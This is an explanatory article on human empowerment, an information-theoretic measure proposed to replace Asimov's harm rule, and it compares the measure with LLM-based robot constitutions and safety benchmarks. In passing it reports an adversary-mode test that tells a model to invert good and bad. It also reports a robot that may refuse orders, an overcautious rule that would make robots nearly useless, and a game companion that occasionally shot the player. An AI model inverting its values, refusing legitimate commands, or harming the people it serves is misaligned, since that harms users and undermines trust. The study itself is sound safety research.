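# Human empowerment as a replacement for harm rules in robotics

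## Asimov's harm rule and the measure called empowerment

Human empowerment measures, in bits, how much a person's possible actions over a short period could change what that person perceives at the end of it. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that a robot should compute this number and act to keep it high instead of obeying a written rule against harming people. Three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire had introduced empowerment in 2005 as an all-purpose motive for artificial agents, and at first each agent computed only its own empowerment.

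The harm rule is the first of the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov set out in his 1942 short story "Runaround". Under the First Law, a robot "may not injure a human being", and it also may not stand by and let someone come to harm through its inaction. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws.

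The First Law contains two rules. The injury clause limits the robot's own conduct, so a robot that is switched off satisfies it. The inaction clause is much more demanding because the robot has to notice a danger, predict what will happen if it does nothing, and step in. Asimov traced this clause to a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough, in which people must not kill but needn't go out of their way to keep anyone alive.

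Asimov also tried removing the inaction clause. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), people work around low doses of radiation that are safe for them for a short time but destroy a robot's brain, and robots keep destroying themselves in unnecessary rescues. The humans respond by building a few robots whose First Law only forbids injuring humans. This leaves a loophole, because such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it can catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. Dropping the weight doesn't injure anyone while the robot can still catch it, and failing to catch it is inaction, which the modified law allows.

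A replacement for the First Law must both keep the robot from hurting people and give it a reason to help them. Salge and Polani propose a single quantity, human empowerment, which either the robot's arm or a collapsing shelf can reduce. Whether it can meet both requirements depends on exactly what it measures.

### Actions as messages to the senses

Designers of adaptive systems had to write a new utility function, a score for how good a situation is, for each system and task. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a more general alternative in what animals and people already seek. Rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets a person take up more activities. Good players of the board game Othello value mobility, the number of moves open to them. The paper's slogan for this shared pattern is "everything else being equal, keep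 your options open".

Klyubin and colleagues measure an agent's options by counting the effects of its actions that reach its own senses. They don't count the actions themselves, because many actions may lead to the same result, and one action may lead to different results on different occasions. Their companion paper of the same year, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make one particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, you will never know that you have this control, and it adds nothing to your empowerment.

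The formal version models action and perception as a loop in discrete time steps. At each step the agent gets a sensor reading and picks an action. The action and the current state of the rest of the world determine the next state, possibly with some randomness, and that state produces the next sensor reading. To compute empowerment, one cuts the link from sensing to acting and assumes that the agent is free to perform any sequence of $n$ actions, where $n$ is called the horizon. The world then acts as a communication channel, with the action sequence as its input and the sensor reading $n$ steps later as its output.

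Information theory has a standard way to express how much gets through. The entropy $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the final reading $S$ before anyone has looked. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and eight equally likely results have 3 bits. The conditional entropy $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows which action sequence $A$ the agent performed. The difference between them is the mutual information:

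$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

Mutual information depends on how often the agent uses each sequence. Empowerment removes that dependence by taking the maximum over all possible ways of choosing. For an agent in a world state $r$,

$$\mathfrak{E}(r) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S \mid r) = \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a,s} p(a)\,p(s \mid a,r)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a,r)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(s \mid a',r)}$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability of choosing the sequence $a$, and $p(s \mid a,r)$ is the probability that it leads to the reading $s$. Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity. Researchers still start from this definition. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) carries it over to language-model assistants, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, compare it with a measure of their own that they build around human goals.

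Taking the maximum matters when many actions have the same effect. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 do the same thing and one does something else. If the agent chooses among them evenly, it picks the odd action one time in a hundred, and the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. But the agent has two distinct options, and the capacity is 1 bit because the best way of choosing picks the odd action half the time.

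### Counting outcomes

Without noise, the formula reduces to counting. If every action sequence leads to exactly one reading, knowing the sequence leaves no uncertainty about the reading, so $H(S \mid A) = 0$ and the mutual information equals $H(S)$. This entropy is highest when all possible readings are equally likely, which the agent can arrange by picking one sequence for each reachable reading and using those sequences equally often. With $N$ distinguishable readings, the empowerment is then $\log_2 N$. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the full derivation in *Empowerment — an Introduction*.

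The simplest case is an open floor of square cells. At each step the agent stays put or moves one cell left, right, forward or back, and it senses only its position. After $n$ steps it can be in any of $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells. That is 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 25 after three, which gives an empowerment of 2.32, 3.70 and 4.64 bits. There are 125 different three-step sequences, but most of them end in a cell that another sequence also reaches, and extra routes to the same cell don't increase empowerment.

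Because empowerment is logarithmic, losing 1 bit always halves the number of outcomes, whether from 1,000 to 500 or from 4 to 2. Empowerment is lowest, at zero bits, when all of an agent's actions lead to the same reading. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death as zero empowerment, because once a predator has eaten the agent, all its actions have the same effect.

Noise is where capacity parts company with counting. Take someone in a powered wheelchair who can press left or right, and suppose that the chair goes the wrong way 11% of the time. Both destinations are still reachable, so a count would still give 1 bit. The capacity of a two-way choice with error rate $q$ is

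$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

and for $q = 0.11$ this is 1 − 0.35 − 0.15, or half a bit. Two such unreliable switches, if they fail independently, are worth one reliable one. An error rate of 1% already costs 0.08 bits, and at 50% the switch is useless and the capacity is zero. Oddly, at 100% the capacity is back to a full bit. A chair that always goes the wrong way is perfectly controllable once its user has learned to press the other button. Capacity depends on whether different actions reliably make a difference, and whether the result was the one intended doesn't enter into it.

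Salge and Polani note that errors in the robot's own forecast lower the empowerment score in the same way as chance in the environment. A robot that has not yet learned what effects a person's movements have will therefore give that person a low score, even though the person has lost no ability to act.

### The example person

An example with an invented person shows how very different harms can be expressed in the same unit, bits. The person stands on an open floor with a horizon of three steps. At each step they can stay or move one cell, and at the same time put each hand into any of 8 settings (open, pinching, pointing and so on). Every action works as intended, and at the end they sense their position and the setting of each hand. They can reach 25 cells, so there are 25 × 8 × 8 = 1,600 distinct outcomes, or 10.64 bits. Because position and hand settings can be chosen independently,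 this total is the sum of 4.64 bits for position and 3 for each hand. The figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy to check, and a real hand can do far more than eight things.

The empowerment value depends on which horizon, actions and senses the designer chooses. The robot's human model consists of a list of what a person can do and sense, and a forecast of what follows from each action. Building this model is hard in practice because the robot must first pick out the human in its surroundings and then work out what that human can do and perceive.

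The horizon alone moves the score by more than two bits:

| Horizon | Possible action sequences | Floor cells | Outcomes including hands | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 320 | 5 | 320 | 8.32 bits |
| 2 steps | 102,400 | 13 | 832 | 9.70 bits |
| 3 steps | 32,768,000 | 25 | 1,600 | 10.64 bits |

A short horizon misses whatever lies just beyond it. Salge, Glackin and Polani point out that with a horizon of one step, an agent in a room whose walls are one step away scores the same as an agent in an open field. A very long horizon can take in so much that every place scores the same. In a maze of 100 cells, an agent with 100 steps can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Salge and his coauthors call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because every situation looks alike to an all-powerful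 being.

The clearest demonstration of how the choice of actions and senses affects empowerment is still a 2005 experiment in which Klyubin and colleagues placed a box on an open floor. Without the box, an agent with five steps can reach 61 cells, which gives a score of 5.93 bits. A box that the agent can't move blocks some routes, and the score right beside it falls to 5.86 bits, or 58 cells. If the agent can push the box and perceive where it is, the score near the box rises as high as 7.79 bits, because the same final position of the agent can now occur with different positions of the box. If the agent can push the box but can't perceive it, the score is 5.93 bits everywhere, because empowerment doesn't count changes the agent can't perceive.

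If the designer of the example person's model included only a sense of position, the score would be 4.64 bits, and a robot looking after that person would have no reason to protect their hands. Salge and Polani acknowledge that the choice of human sensors determines which of a person's capacities the robot will preserve.

Adding every available sense to the measure can reward an agent for learning to harm itself. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to maximise its own empowerment in Crafter, a survival game in the style of Minecraft, and deliberately restricted the measure to the agent's inventory. Had they included health, hunger and thirst, the agent would have gained empowerment from precise control over those levels, including the ability to worsen its own health.

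Definitions of empowerment also differ in when the agent's sensing counts. In the 2005 definition, the agent chooses a whole action sequence in advance, and only the final sensor reading counts. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, let the agent react to what it observes along the way and count the entire path. In a world without noise, their version equals $\log_2$ of the number of distinguishable paths. Three steps on the open floor allow 125 paths, which gives an empowerment of 6.97 bits instead of the 4.64 bits under the 2005 definition. The example person's 10.64 bits also follow the 2005 definition.

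### Computing the score and acting on it

With noise, counting no longer works, and researchers must find the maximum numerically, usually with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut devised independently in 1972. The algorithm takes the probabilities $p(s \mid a,r)$ and computes the channel capacity and the action probabilities that achieve it.

The algorithm starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. For each sequence it then works out how far the expected readings after that sequence differ from the average over all sequences:

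$$d_a = \sum_s p(s \mid a,r)\,\ln \frac{p(s \mid a,r)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(s \mid a',r)}$$

It multiplies each probability $p(a)$ by $e^{d_a}$, rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and repeats until the capacity estimate converges. This shifts probability from redundant sequences to those with distinctive results. With the hundred actions, one round raises the odd action's probability from 1% to 50%.

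The table can get very large. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), which uses the algorithm to get exact values, notes that each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of available actions. The example person has 320 combined actions per step, which produces the nearly 33 million sequences in the table above, even though this person can do little more than move around and wiggle their fingers. Exact computation is infeasible in large settings, so Ji and colleagues instead have their agent learn a repertoire of skills and estimate how many it can tell apart by their results. This gives a lower bound on the true empowerment.

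The score does not predict what anyone will do, however the robot gets it. To attain the example person's 10.64 bits, actions must be chosen so that each of the 1,600 outcomes is equally likely, which is not how people cross a room. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state that this maximising distribution serves to score a state, not to predict human behaviour. It is easy to mistake for a prediction because the 2005 papers also describe it as the distribution an agent should follow to get the most information into its sensors. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes empowerment as a property of a state, of how the world works and of the available actions. Because empowerment is already a maximum, an agent cannot improve the score of a given state through its behaviour and can only move to a state with a higher score.

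In the simplest scheme that Salge and Polani describe, the robot chooses one action at a time to maximize human empowerment. For each action it could take, it predicts the resulting state and computes the person's empowerment there. If an action might lead to several states, the robot averages the empowerment across them. It then takes the action with the highest score.

They use a cliff to illustrate the difference between having an option and using it. An agent may rate a spot at the edge highly because jumping is one more option there. It doesn't jump, because at the bottom it would be broken or face a long climb back. If its footing is unreliable, it predicts some accidental falls from the edge and keeps a little further back.

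## The case for replacing written harm rules with empowerment

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani accepted the aim of the harm rule. They expected most people to agree with the sentiment of Asimov's laws, and they repeated his remark that the laws only spell out what people want from any tool. But they objected to expressing the laws in language. To follow a written rule, a robot must work out which situations it covers, connect the word "harm" to what its sensors register, and settle cases in which people disagree about the word. Salge and Polani argued that robots could do none of this, and they proposed empowerment, a number that a robot can compute without language.

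Other roboticists had made the same complaint in 2009, when some said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into their machines because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Since then, companies have used language models to control robots, and someone can give such a robot a rule in English by typing it into the prompt, without any programming. Part of the 2017 argument was about what machines could do at the time, so each premise needs checking again.

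### Which situations a rule covers

A rule against harm doesn't list the facts a robot has to check. Handing someone a cup of coffee, for example, is harmless unless the coffee is hot and the person is a toddler. Salge and Polani connect this difficulty to the frame problem, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed in a 1984 essay. Any action has countless consequences, and a machine needs a way to pick out the few that matter without first going through all the others.

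Language models offer a way around this, because their training text contains much about what people consider relevant. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt on real robots. Google DeepMind ran 53 robots in four office buildings over seven months, and they attempted everyday tasks 77,000 times. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, described what a robot's camera showed. A language model then proposed tasks, and in a second pass a language model checked them against a list of rules that the team called a robot constitution.

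The list opened with a rewritten version of the Three Laws. Its first rule was "A robot may not injure a human being", without the inaction clause. Ahn and colleagues explain that their robots had limited agency and that they didn't want to bias them towards inaction. The second reason is odd, because the clause they dropped demands action. They also ranked the robot's own existence above obedience, because they thought the robots needed more protection from people's requests than people needed from the robots.

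This is essentially the rule that the modified robots in "Little Lost Robot" follow. The loophole from the story hardly arose here, because further rules barred the robots from tasks involving humans, animals or other living things, from handling sharp or electrical objects, and from lifting anything heavier than a book. The designers had limited the robots' tasks so narrowly that a robot seldom had to decide what counted as harm.

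Even so, the rules made a large difference. The researchers set up five scenes with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals, and assessed the proposed tasks. Without rules, 9 of 50 tasks were safe and feasible. Adding the constitution to the prompt that generates tasks raised the number to 35 of 50. When the checking step used the constitution too, 30 proposals got through, of which 25 were safe and feasible. In ordinary scenes, the check caught only 17 of 31 unsuitable tasks, and human operators rejected the other 14. Ahn and colleagues state that prompting a model doesn't guarantee that it will follow the prompt, and they kept emergency stops, force limits and human supervisors.

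A year later, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at the same company tested a much wider scope in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They built a benchmark called ASIMOV from American hospital injury reports, images of homes and offices to which an image generator had added a hazard, and ethical dilemmas, many from science fiction. Each item pairs a situation with an instruction. People voted on whether the instruction was undesirable, and a model's score is the share of items on which its answer matches theirs. The answer can depend on context. For example, cutting off a table leg with a chainsaw may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

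A model without a constitution answers whether the instruction is undesirable. A model with one answers whether the instruction violates it, which is an easier question. The researchers also ran an adversary mode, in which the prompt tells the model to swap its notions of good and bad while still sticking strictly to its constitution. Whatever agreement remains should come mostly from the written text. These are the scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a test where guessing gets about half the answers right:

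| Rules in the prompt | Length in characters | Agreement with people | Agreement in adversary mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws after ten automatic amendments | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| A version of the Hippocratic Oath | 1,860 | 85.6% | 58.1% |
| Machine-written constitution with the best average | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

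In normal mode, Asimov's wording gains 1.5 points over no rules, and some of that gain may come from the easier question. The instruction "Do no harm" scores 86.3%, slightly more than the Three Laws. It gives little guidance on specific hazards such as mandoline slicers and wet floors, and Sermanet and colleagues suspect that the score reflects the underlying model more than the rule. On the hospital injuries alone, the Three Laws lowered Gemini's agreement from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. The text of the rules matters far more in adversary mode, where long and specific constitutions tend to perform best.

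The scope premise no longer holds up well as a claim about what robots can do. These models are old by now, and they already agreed with people in more than four cases out of five. The benchmark helps them a good deal, though, because it describes each situation in a few sentences that mostly contain the facts that matter. A robot mopping a school corridor has to notice the wet floor without being told. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with bodies, calls static text tests a useful but limited reference, because a real system acts in a continuous loop in which a single action can immediately change the risks.

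### Connecting the word to a sensor

Salge and Polani saw a deeper problem in perception. They doubted that robots and people could share a language, because a robot senses things like distances, joint forces and pixels, and so perceives the world very differently from a person. If they can't share one, wording a rule carefully won't help, because the robot can't connect the word "harm" to anything it perceives.

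Vision-language models have made much of this premise outdated. One part of the ASIMOV benchmark consists of pictures with instructions such as "Place finger under this", where whether the instruction is safe depends entirely on what "this" is. In a live video test, Sermanet and colleagues asked a model to judge an instruction to use the tool on the left, a knife, on whatever was on the cutting board. The model found no violation when a banana was on the board, but when a hand was there, it gave a violation score of 92% and proposed removing the hand from the board.

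The connection is weaker in video. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a second version of the benchmark and reports results for the leading models of September 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury from a written scenario in 92.3% of cases on average. On short generated videos, accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5. Even from text, the best models correctly predicted how a proposed action would change the risk only 74% of the time, and how severe the most likely injury would be afterwards only 66% of the time.

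The videos also test the First Law's ban on allowing harm through inaction, which AutoRT left out. A model has to identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have intervened to prevent the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from the human answer by 0.75 seconds on average, and were within half a second of it in 56% of the videos. That is respectable, but errors of this size can matter because a person who falls off a chair hits the floor in well under a second.

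Models did worst with rules about the robot's own body. A typical prompt states that each arm can carry 10 kg and then asks the model to point at the objects it may lift. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the answers broke the stated limits. Jindal and colleagues then trained models on worked reasoning about such limits. These models did better than all the others, so the weakness looks fixable.

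Newer systems apply such judgements while the robot is working. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a further benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. It measures, among other things, whether the model that plans a robot's actions refuses unsafe requests from the model that moves the limbs, and whether it asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can also stop the robot if someone comes too close. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains in following safety instructions and on a test of human proximity. The company still surrounds the model with physical and operational safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares these safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, because none is a perfect barrier alone.

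Robots can now attach the word "harm" to what they perceive, though unevenly. Empowerment depends on perception too, because a robot has to apply its human model to the same camera images. If it overlooks the hand on the cutting board, it will detect neither a violation of its constitution nor a loss of hand settings. Sermanet and colleagues describe a robot that receives only text and is told to deliver the cake on its back, when the package is really a bomb. They note that no constitution can help in that case. Empowerment can't help either, because the robot would compute the channel capacity from the same false description.

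### Cases where people disagree

Salge and Polani argue that even a robot with perfect perception and a lawyer's understanding of English couldn't settle what a written harm rule means, because lawyers themselves disagree. Courts argue over what counts as harm, people have debated the meaning of the amendments to the US Constitution for decades, and Asimov's robots find loopholes that people don't expect. In *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, a 2017 interview in Quanta Magazine, Salge said that one shortcoming of the Three Laws is that "language has a high degree of ambiguity".

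Researchers have tried to remove the ambiguity by rewriting the rules, with mixed results. A robot that follows the First Law literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because it injures the patient. Sermanet and colleagues had a language model search for such cases and amend the law to cover them, and the model added a qualification about minimising harm. The procedure improved several machine-written constitutions. It also raised the score of an expanded version of Asimov's laws from five to seven out of seven on a set of dangerous driving commands. But on the whole benchmark, the Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment agree with people less often than Asimov's original, as the table above shows.

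Clearly worded rules can also produce unintended results. In the live tests, a model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues decline to call the egg objection a mistake, since people disagree about using animals for food.

A companion study, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), reports more encouraging results. It used a language model to recall decisions by robots and AI systems in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and to invent alternatives to each. People then judged 264 possible answers to 51 of the resulting questions. The fictional machines' decisions matched human judgement 21.2% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched it 79.4% of the time without rules, 91.0% with the Three Laws and 95.8% with a version of the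 laws amended once. In adversary mode, the same amendment cut agreement from 70.9% to 45.0%. Misread instructions are the most common reason for bad decisions in the stories, and Sermanet and colleagues infer that modern models don't have this problem.

However, those percentages count only the 189 answers on which all the human judges agreed. Jindal and colleagues likewise discarded scenarios on which their five raters disagreed too much. This is sensible because a benchmark needs right answers, but it removes the cases that the ambiguity premise is about, in which competent speakers can't agree on what harm is. High scores on the remaining cases therefore don't count against the premise.

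Sermanet and colleagues, who write robot constitutions, accept that rules will always have ambiguous corner cases and that no single set suits every place. Under one of their machine-written rules, the robot had to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision. That rule would make a household robot nearly useless, but a hospital might want it.

The premise that harm rules are ambiguous has thus held up best, but it isn't obvious that it favours empowerment. A formula contains no ambiguous words, but somebody still has to choose its values. If a robot takes away a smoker's cigarettes, people will argue about whether this is harm or protection. In terms of empowerment, the answer depends on the horizon $n$, because the smoker has one option fewer over the next hour but perhaps a great many more over thirty years. The disagreement about harm therefore becomes a disagreement about how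 large $n$ should be.

With empowerment, designers must settle what counts as harm before the robot moves, by choosing the horizon, the actions and the senses. After that, the same forecast always gets the same score, whereas a language model with a constitution interprets the rule afresh each time. But anyone can read a written rule and cross it out, which is one of the main reasons Sermanet and colleagues give for preferring constitutions. This reason is less persuasive for their best-scoring constitution because it is about as long as a short novel.

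### A score for any body

Salge and Polani want a guideline to do more than forbid actions. It should help a robot find something useful to do in a situation that nobody planned for, and choose between different ways of doing the same job. It should also improve on the kill switch as the default response to danger, because a robot performing a vital function can do harm by stopping.

Constitutions do little to help a robot choose among acceptable actions. AutoRT uses its rules to sort tasks into acceptable and unacceptable, and the robot then picks an acceptable one at random. Parada notes that stopping when a person comes too close is still a key requirement for robots that work beside people. A robot that scores every possible action by the person's empowerment can also rank the acceptable ones, and it can use the same calculation whether it is stacking shelves or idle.

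Empowerment also adjusts to the robot's body without new rules. AutoRT's written rules had to include the fact that the robot had only one arm. In an empowerment calculation, the forecast of what the robot's movements will do already accounts for this. Adding a second arm adds outcomes to the forecast, which changes the scores automatically. The forecast can also be incomplete. Salge explained to Quanta Magazine that an agent only needs to work out how its actions affect its own perception, which is much less than modeling the whole world.

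This is convincing for a robot's own empowerment, since a robot can try out its motors and record what its sensors register. It is less convincing for a person's empowerment, because the robot can't try out the person's hands or read the person's senses. Someone has to supply the human model. Salge and Polani can claim that once this model is passable, the same formula works in a kitchen and in a factory.

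They hadn't shown it working for people in either place. They had demonstrated human empowerment only in simulations and a computer game. Salge told Quanta Magazine that the main obstacle to using a real robot was the computing needed to look far ahead in a rich environment.

### Three quantities for three laws

Salge and Polani propose one channel capacity for each of Asimov's laws. The three differ in whose actions are the input of the channel and whose senses are the output. Write $A^H$ and $S^H$ for the person's actions and senses, and $A^R$ and $S^R$ for the robot's. Each maximum runs over all ways of choosing the actions:

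| Quantity | Definition | Rough counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | $\max I(A^H;S^H)$ | First Law: protect people |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | $\max I(A^H;S^R)$ | Second Law: obey people |
| Robot empowerment | $\max I(A^R;S^R)$ | Third Law: protect yourself |

Human empowerment covers both clauses of the First Law. A robot lowers a person's empowerment when it gets in their way or interferes with the results of their actions, and raises it when it removes an obstacle. In one simulation, the robot moves to block a laser that bars a person's path. Salge and Polani also cite evidence that people mind losing control over outcomes. The psychologist Martin Seligman linked helplessness to poor mental health. In an experiment by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, people associated low empowerment with frustration and did better at a control task when their empowerment was high.

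Salge sees another advantage in empowerment over a harm rule. He told Quanta Magazine that the robots in one of Asimov's books end up putting humans into some kind of safe container. A duty to preserve people's options can't require such confinement, though a duty to prevent all harm can seem to.

But human empowerment gives a robot no reason to stay nearby. Once the robot is too far away to affect the person within the horizon, every position scores the same, so it may drift away. Salge and Polani therefore add transfer empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions can change what the robot senses.

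Suppose the example person has a helper robot. The robot reads the setting of the person's right hand at the first step, and by the third step it has rolled to one of eight places, a different one for each setting. The robot senses only its own position. The person can therefore produce any of eight readings in the robot's sensor, which gives $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of transfer empowerment. If the robot ignores the hand and the person can't affect it in any other way, transfer empowerment is zero.

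The score doesn't depend on which setting sends the robot where. A robot that rolls to the window when the person points at the door still scores 3 bits, as long as it does so every time. Salge and Polani accept this and see a benefit, because people can learn how a consistent robot reacts and use their movements as a simple command language. Under the Second Law, however, a robot must go to the door when someone orders it there, even if the person hasn't learned that pointing at the lamp would send it there.

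The channel could also run the other way, from the robot's actions to the person's senses. In a computer game, this version kept a companion character close to the player, even through narrow corridors. Salge and Polani advise against it for robots because it can reward a robot for taking control away from the person.

Robot empowerment is the original 2005 measure, and it falls to zero when the robot breaks. In earlier simulations, it was sufficient on its own to balance a pendulum and stabilise a bicycle, although nobody had specified balance as a goal. A physical robot used it in 2013 to keep clear of walls and tight passages while following a person, but the person-following behaviour was hard-coded.

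On its own, this quantity can drive a robot away from people, because their unpredictable movements make the results of its actions noisier. The game companion kept out of the player's line of fire for a similar reason. Its model treated all of the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, as if the player were "kind of a psychopath", as Salge told Quanta Magazine. The researchers fixed this by adding to the model an assumption that the player wouldn't kill the companion.

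Transfer empowerment and robot empowerment can conflict. In one simulation, the robot shuts down whenever it is within a fixed distance of a person. Near that distance, the person's next step can determine whether the robot keeps running, so transfer empowerment rises slightly there, while robot empowerment begins to drop. Salge and Polani explain that control over a shared variable, here the robot's position, is a limited resource, so if one party has full control, the other has none.

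The designer decides where human empowerment ends and transfer empowerment begins. If the person and the robot could both sense everything, the two would be equal. Salge and Polani separate them by giving each party its own senses, because they expect one bit of human empowerment to be worth more than one bit of transfer empowerment.

### Folding the three into one

The three quantities could be ranked like Asimov's laws, so that the robot maximises human empowerment first and uses the others only to break ties. Because the quantities are real-valued, ties would be rare. Some action would nearly always raise the person's empowerment by a thousandth of a bit, and a robot with strict priorities would sacrifice itself for that gain. A weighted sum avoids this problem but requires a justification for the weights.

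Salge and Polani suggest that human empowerment might be enough on its own. People build robots to extend their own abilities, so a broken or unresponsive robot will sooner or later leave them with fewer options. Salge and Polani conjecture that a robot that forecasts accurately enough and far enough ahead would detect these losses when it calculates human empowerment. It would then look after itself and respond to people without needing a separate quantity for either, and the calculation would determine how much weight each gets.

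The helper robot shows how this could work. If the example person can also perceive where the robot is, then over three steps they can use the right hand to send it to any of 8 places, change the hand's setting, and still finish in any cell with any pair of hand settings. That makes 1,600 × 8 = 12,800 outcomes, or 13.64 bits. If the robot breaks down or stops responding, the score falls back to 10.64 bits. Staying in working order and responding to the hand therefore preserves 3 bits of the person's empowerment, which gives the robot a reason to do both. With a horizon of one step, the robot has no time to move, so the person's score is 8.32 bits whether or not the robot works, and the robot no longer has that reason.

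Salge and Polani didn't test the conjecture, and long horizons create other difficulties. Ten steps already give the example person about $10^{25}$ action sequences. Forecast errors grow with the horizon. Scores also level out, as they do in the 100-cell maze, so they mainly reflect irreversible losses. That might be enough for self-preservation, since a robot's destruction is usually irreversible.

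Obedience is a harder case. Suppose the person orders the robot to throw their only spare key into a lake. Nobody gets hurt, so the Second Law requires the robot to do it. But the person will have fewer options later without the key, so a robot that maximises human empowerment over a long horizon has a reason to refuse. As with the cliff edge, having the option raises the person's empowerment, but using it lowers it. Refusing also lowers empowerment, because a robot that ignores some commands gives its owner fewer distinct outcomes to choose from. Which effect is larger depends on the case, so at best the conjecture yields a robot that usually obeys.

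### A heuristic that ranks below the task

Salge and Polani claim less in their 2017 paper than its title suggests. They don't expect a robot to behave exactly as the Three Laws require. They want to capture the intuitions that make people agree with the laws, and they state that their heuristics are not a complete and sufficient account of ethical robot behaviour. They consider human empowerment best suited to obstruction and danger with immediate consequences. For restrictions whose benefits come only later, such as environmental laws, the robot would need a far longer time horizon.

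They also treat safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to the robot's main mission, at least "at this stage". The robot first makes sure it can do its job, then uses empowerment to choose among the ways of doing it. This reverses Asimov's order, in which the First Law stands above every instruction and a robot must abandon a task that would injure someone. A robot that uses empowerment only to choose among ways of completing its task can pick the least damaging one, but if they all injure someone, empowerment gives it no reason to stop.

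## Injury as a loss of working actions and senses

A robot can choose the least damaging way to do a job only if its calculation assigns a penalty to each injury. In terms of channel capacity, an injury is a change in the body that removes actions or leaves the person unable to tell the results of different actions apart. The measure has no term for broken bones or torn skin.

The empowerment formula doesn't separate people from their surroundings, so limiting injury to losses "in the body" adds a condition to it. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, note that empowerment doesn't show whether the agent or its surroundings are breaking down. If someone can't move without a wheelchair, a robot that wrecks the chair takes away as many bits of empowerment as a robot that paralyses someone who could walk equally far. This counts in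 favour of empowerment, because a written ban on injuring people wouldn't obviously cover the chair.

### The cost of a hand, a leg and a life

In a world without noise, an injury that reduces the number of distinct outcomes from $N_{\text{before}}$ to $N_{\text{after}}$ costs

$$\log_2 \frac{N_{\text{before}}}{N_{\text{after}}}$$

bits. The example person starts with 1,600 outcomes, or 10.64 bits. Without the left hand, the person still has 25 floor cells and 8 settings of the right hand. That makes 200 outcomes, or 7.64 bits, so losing the hand costs 3 bits. Losing the right hand as well costs another 3 bits and leaves only the 25 cells.

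Suppose both hands work, but a leg injury lets the person take only one step in the time they used to take three. They can reach 5 cells, which gives 5 × 64 = 320 outcomes, or 8.32 bits. The injury removes 2.32 bits, so a robot that had to choose between injuring the leg and injuring the hand would injure the leg.

The same counting works for smaller injuries. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) gives the opposable thumb as an example of a large gain in empowerment, because it lets people handle so many objects precisely. If five of the hand's eight settings need the thumb, losing it leaves three settings and reduces the hand's empowerment by 1.42 bits, nearly half of its original 3 bits.

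Death leaves only one possible outcome. Since $\log_2 1 = 0$, it removes all 10.64 bits, about three and a half times as many as losing a hand does. But a score of zero doesn't always mean death. Guckelsberger and Salge treat it as a state an agent can't recover from without help, like that of a robot that someone has switched off but could switch on again. A person who faints for longer than the horizon also scores zero, so a robot that looks only three steps ahead would rate such a faint as badly as death.

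### When lost health costs nothing

These figures assume that the robot's forecast already links damage to lost ability. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton describe how the game companion that kept out of the player's line of fire behaved without that link. As in many games, a wounded player could do everything a healthy one could until the last health point was gone. The companion normally looked two moves ahead, so it protected the player only when its lookahead exceeded the player's remaining health. Salge told Quanta Magazine that the companion wasn't really concerned about a player with ten points losing the first eight or nine, and that it occasionally shot the player.

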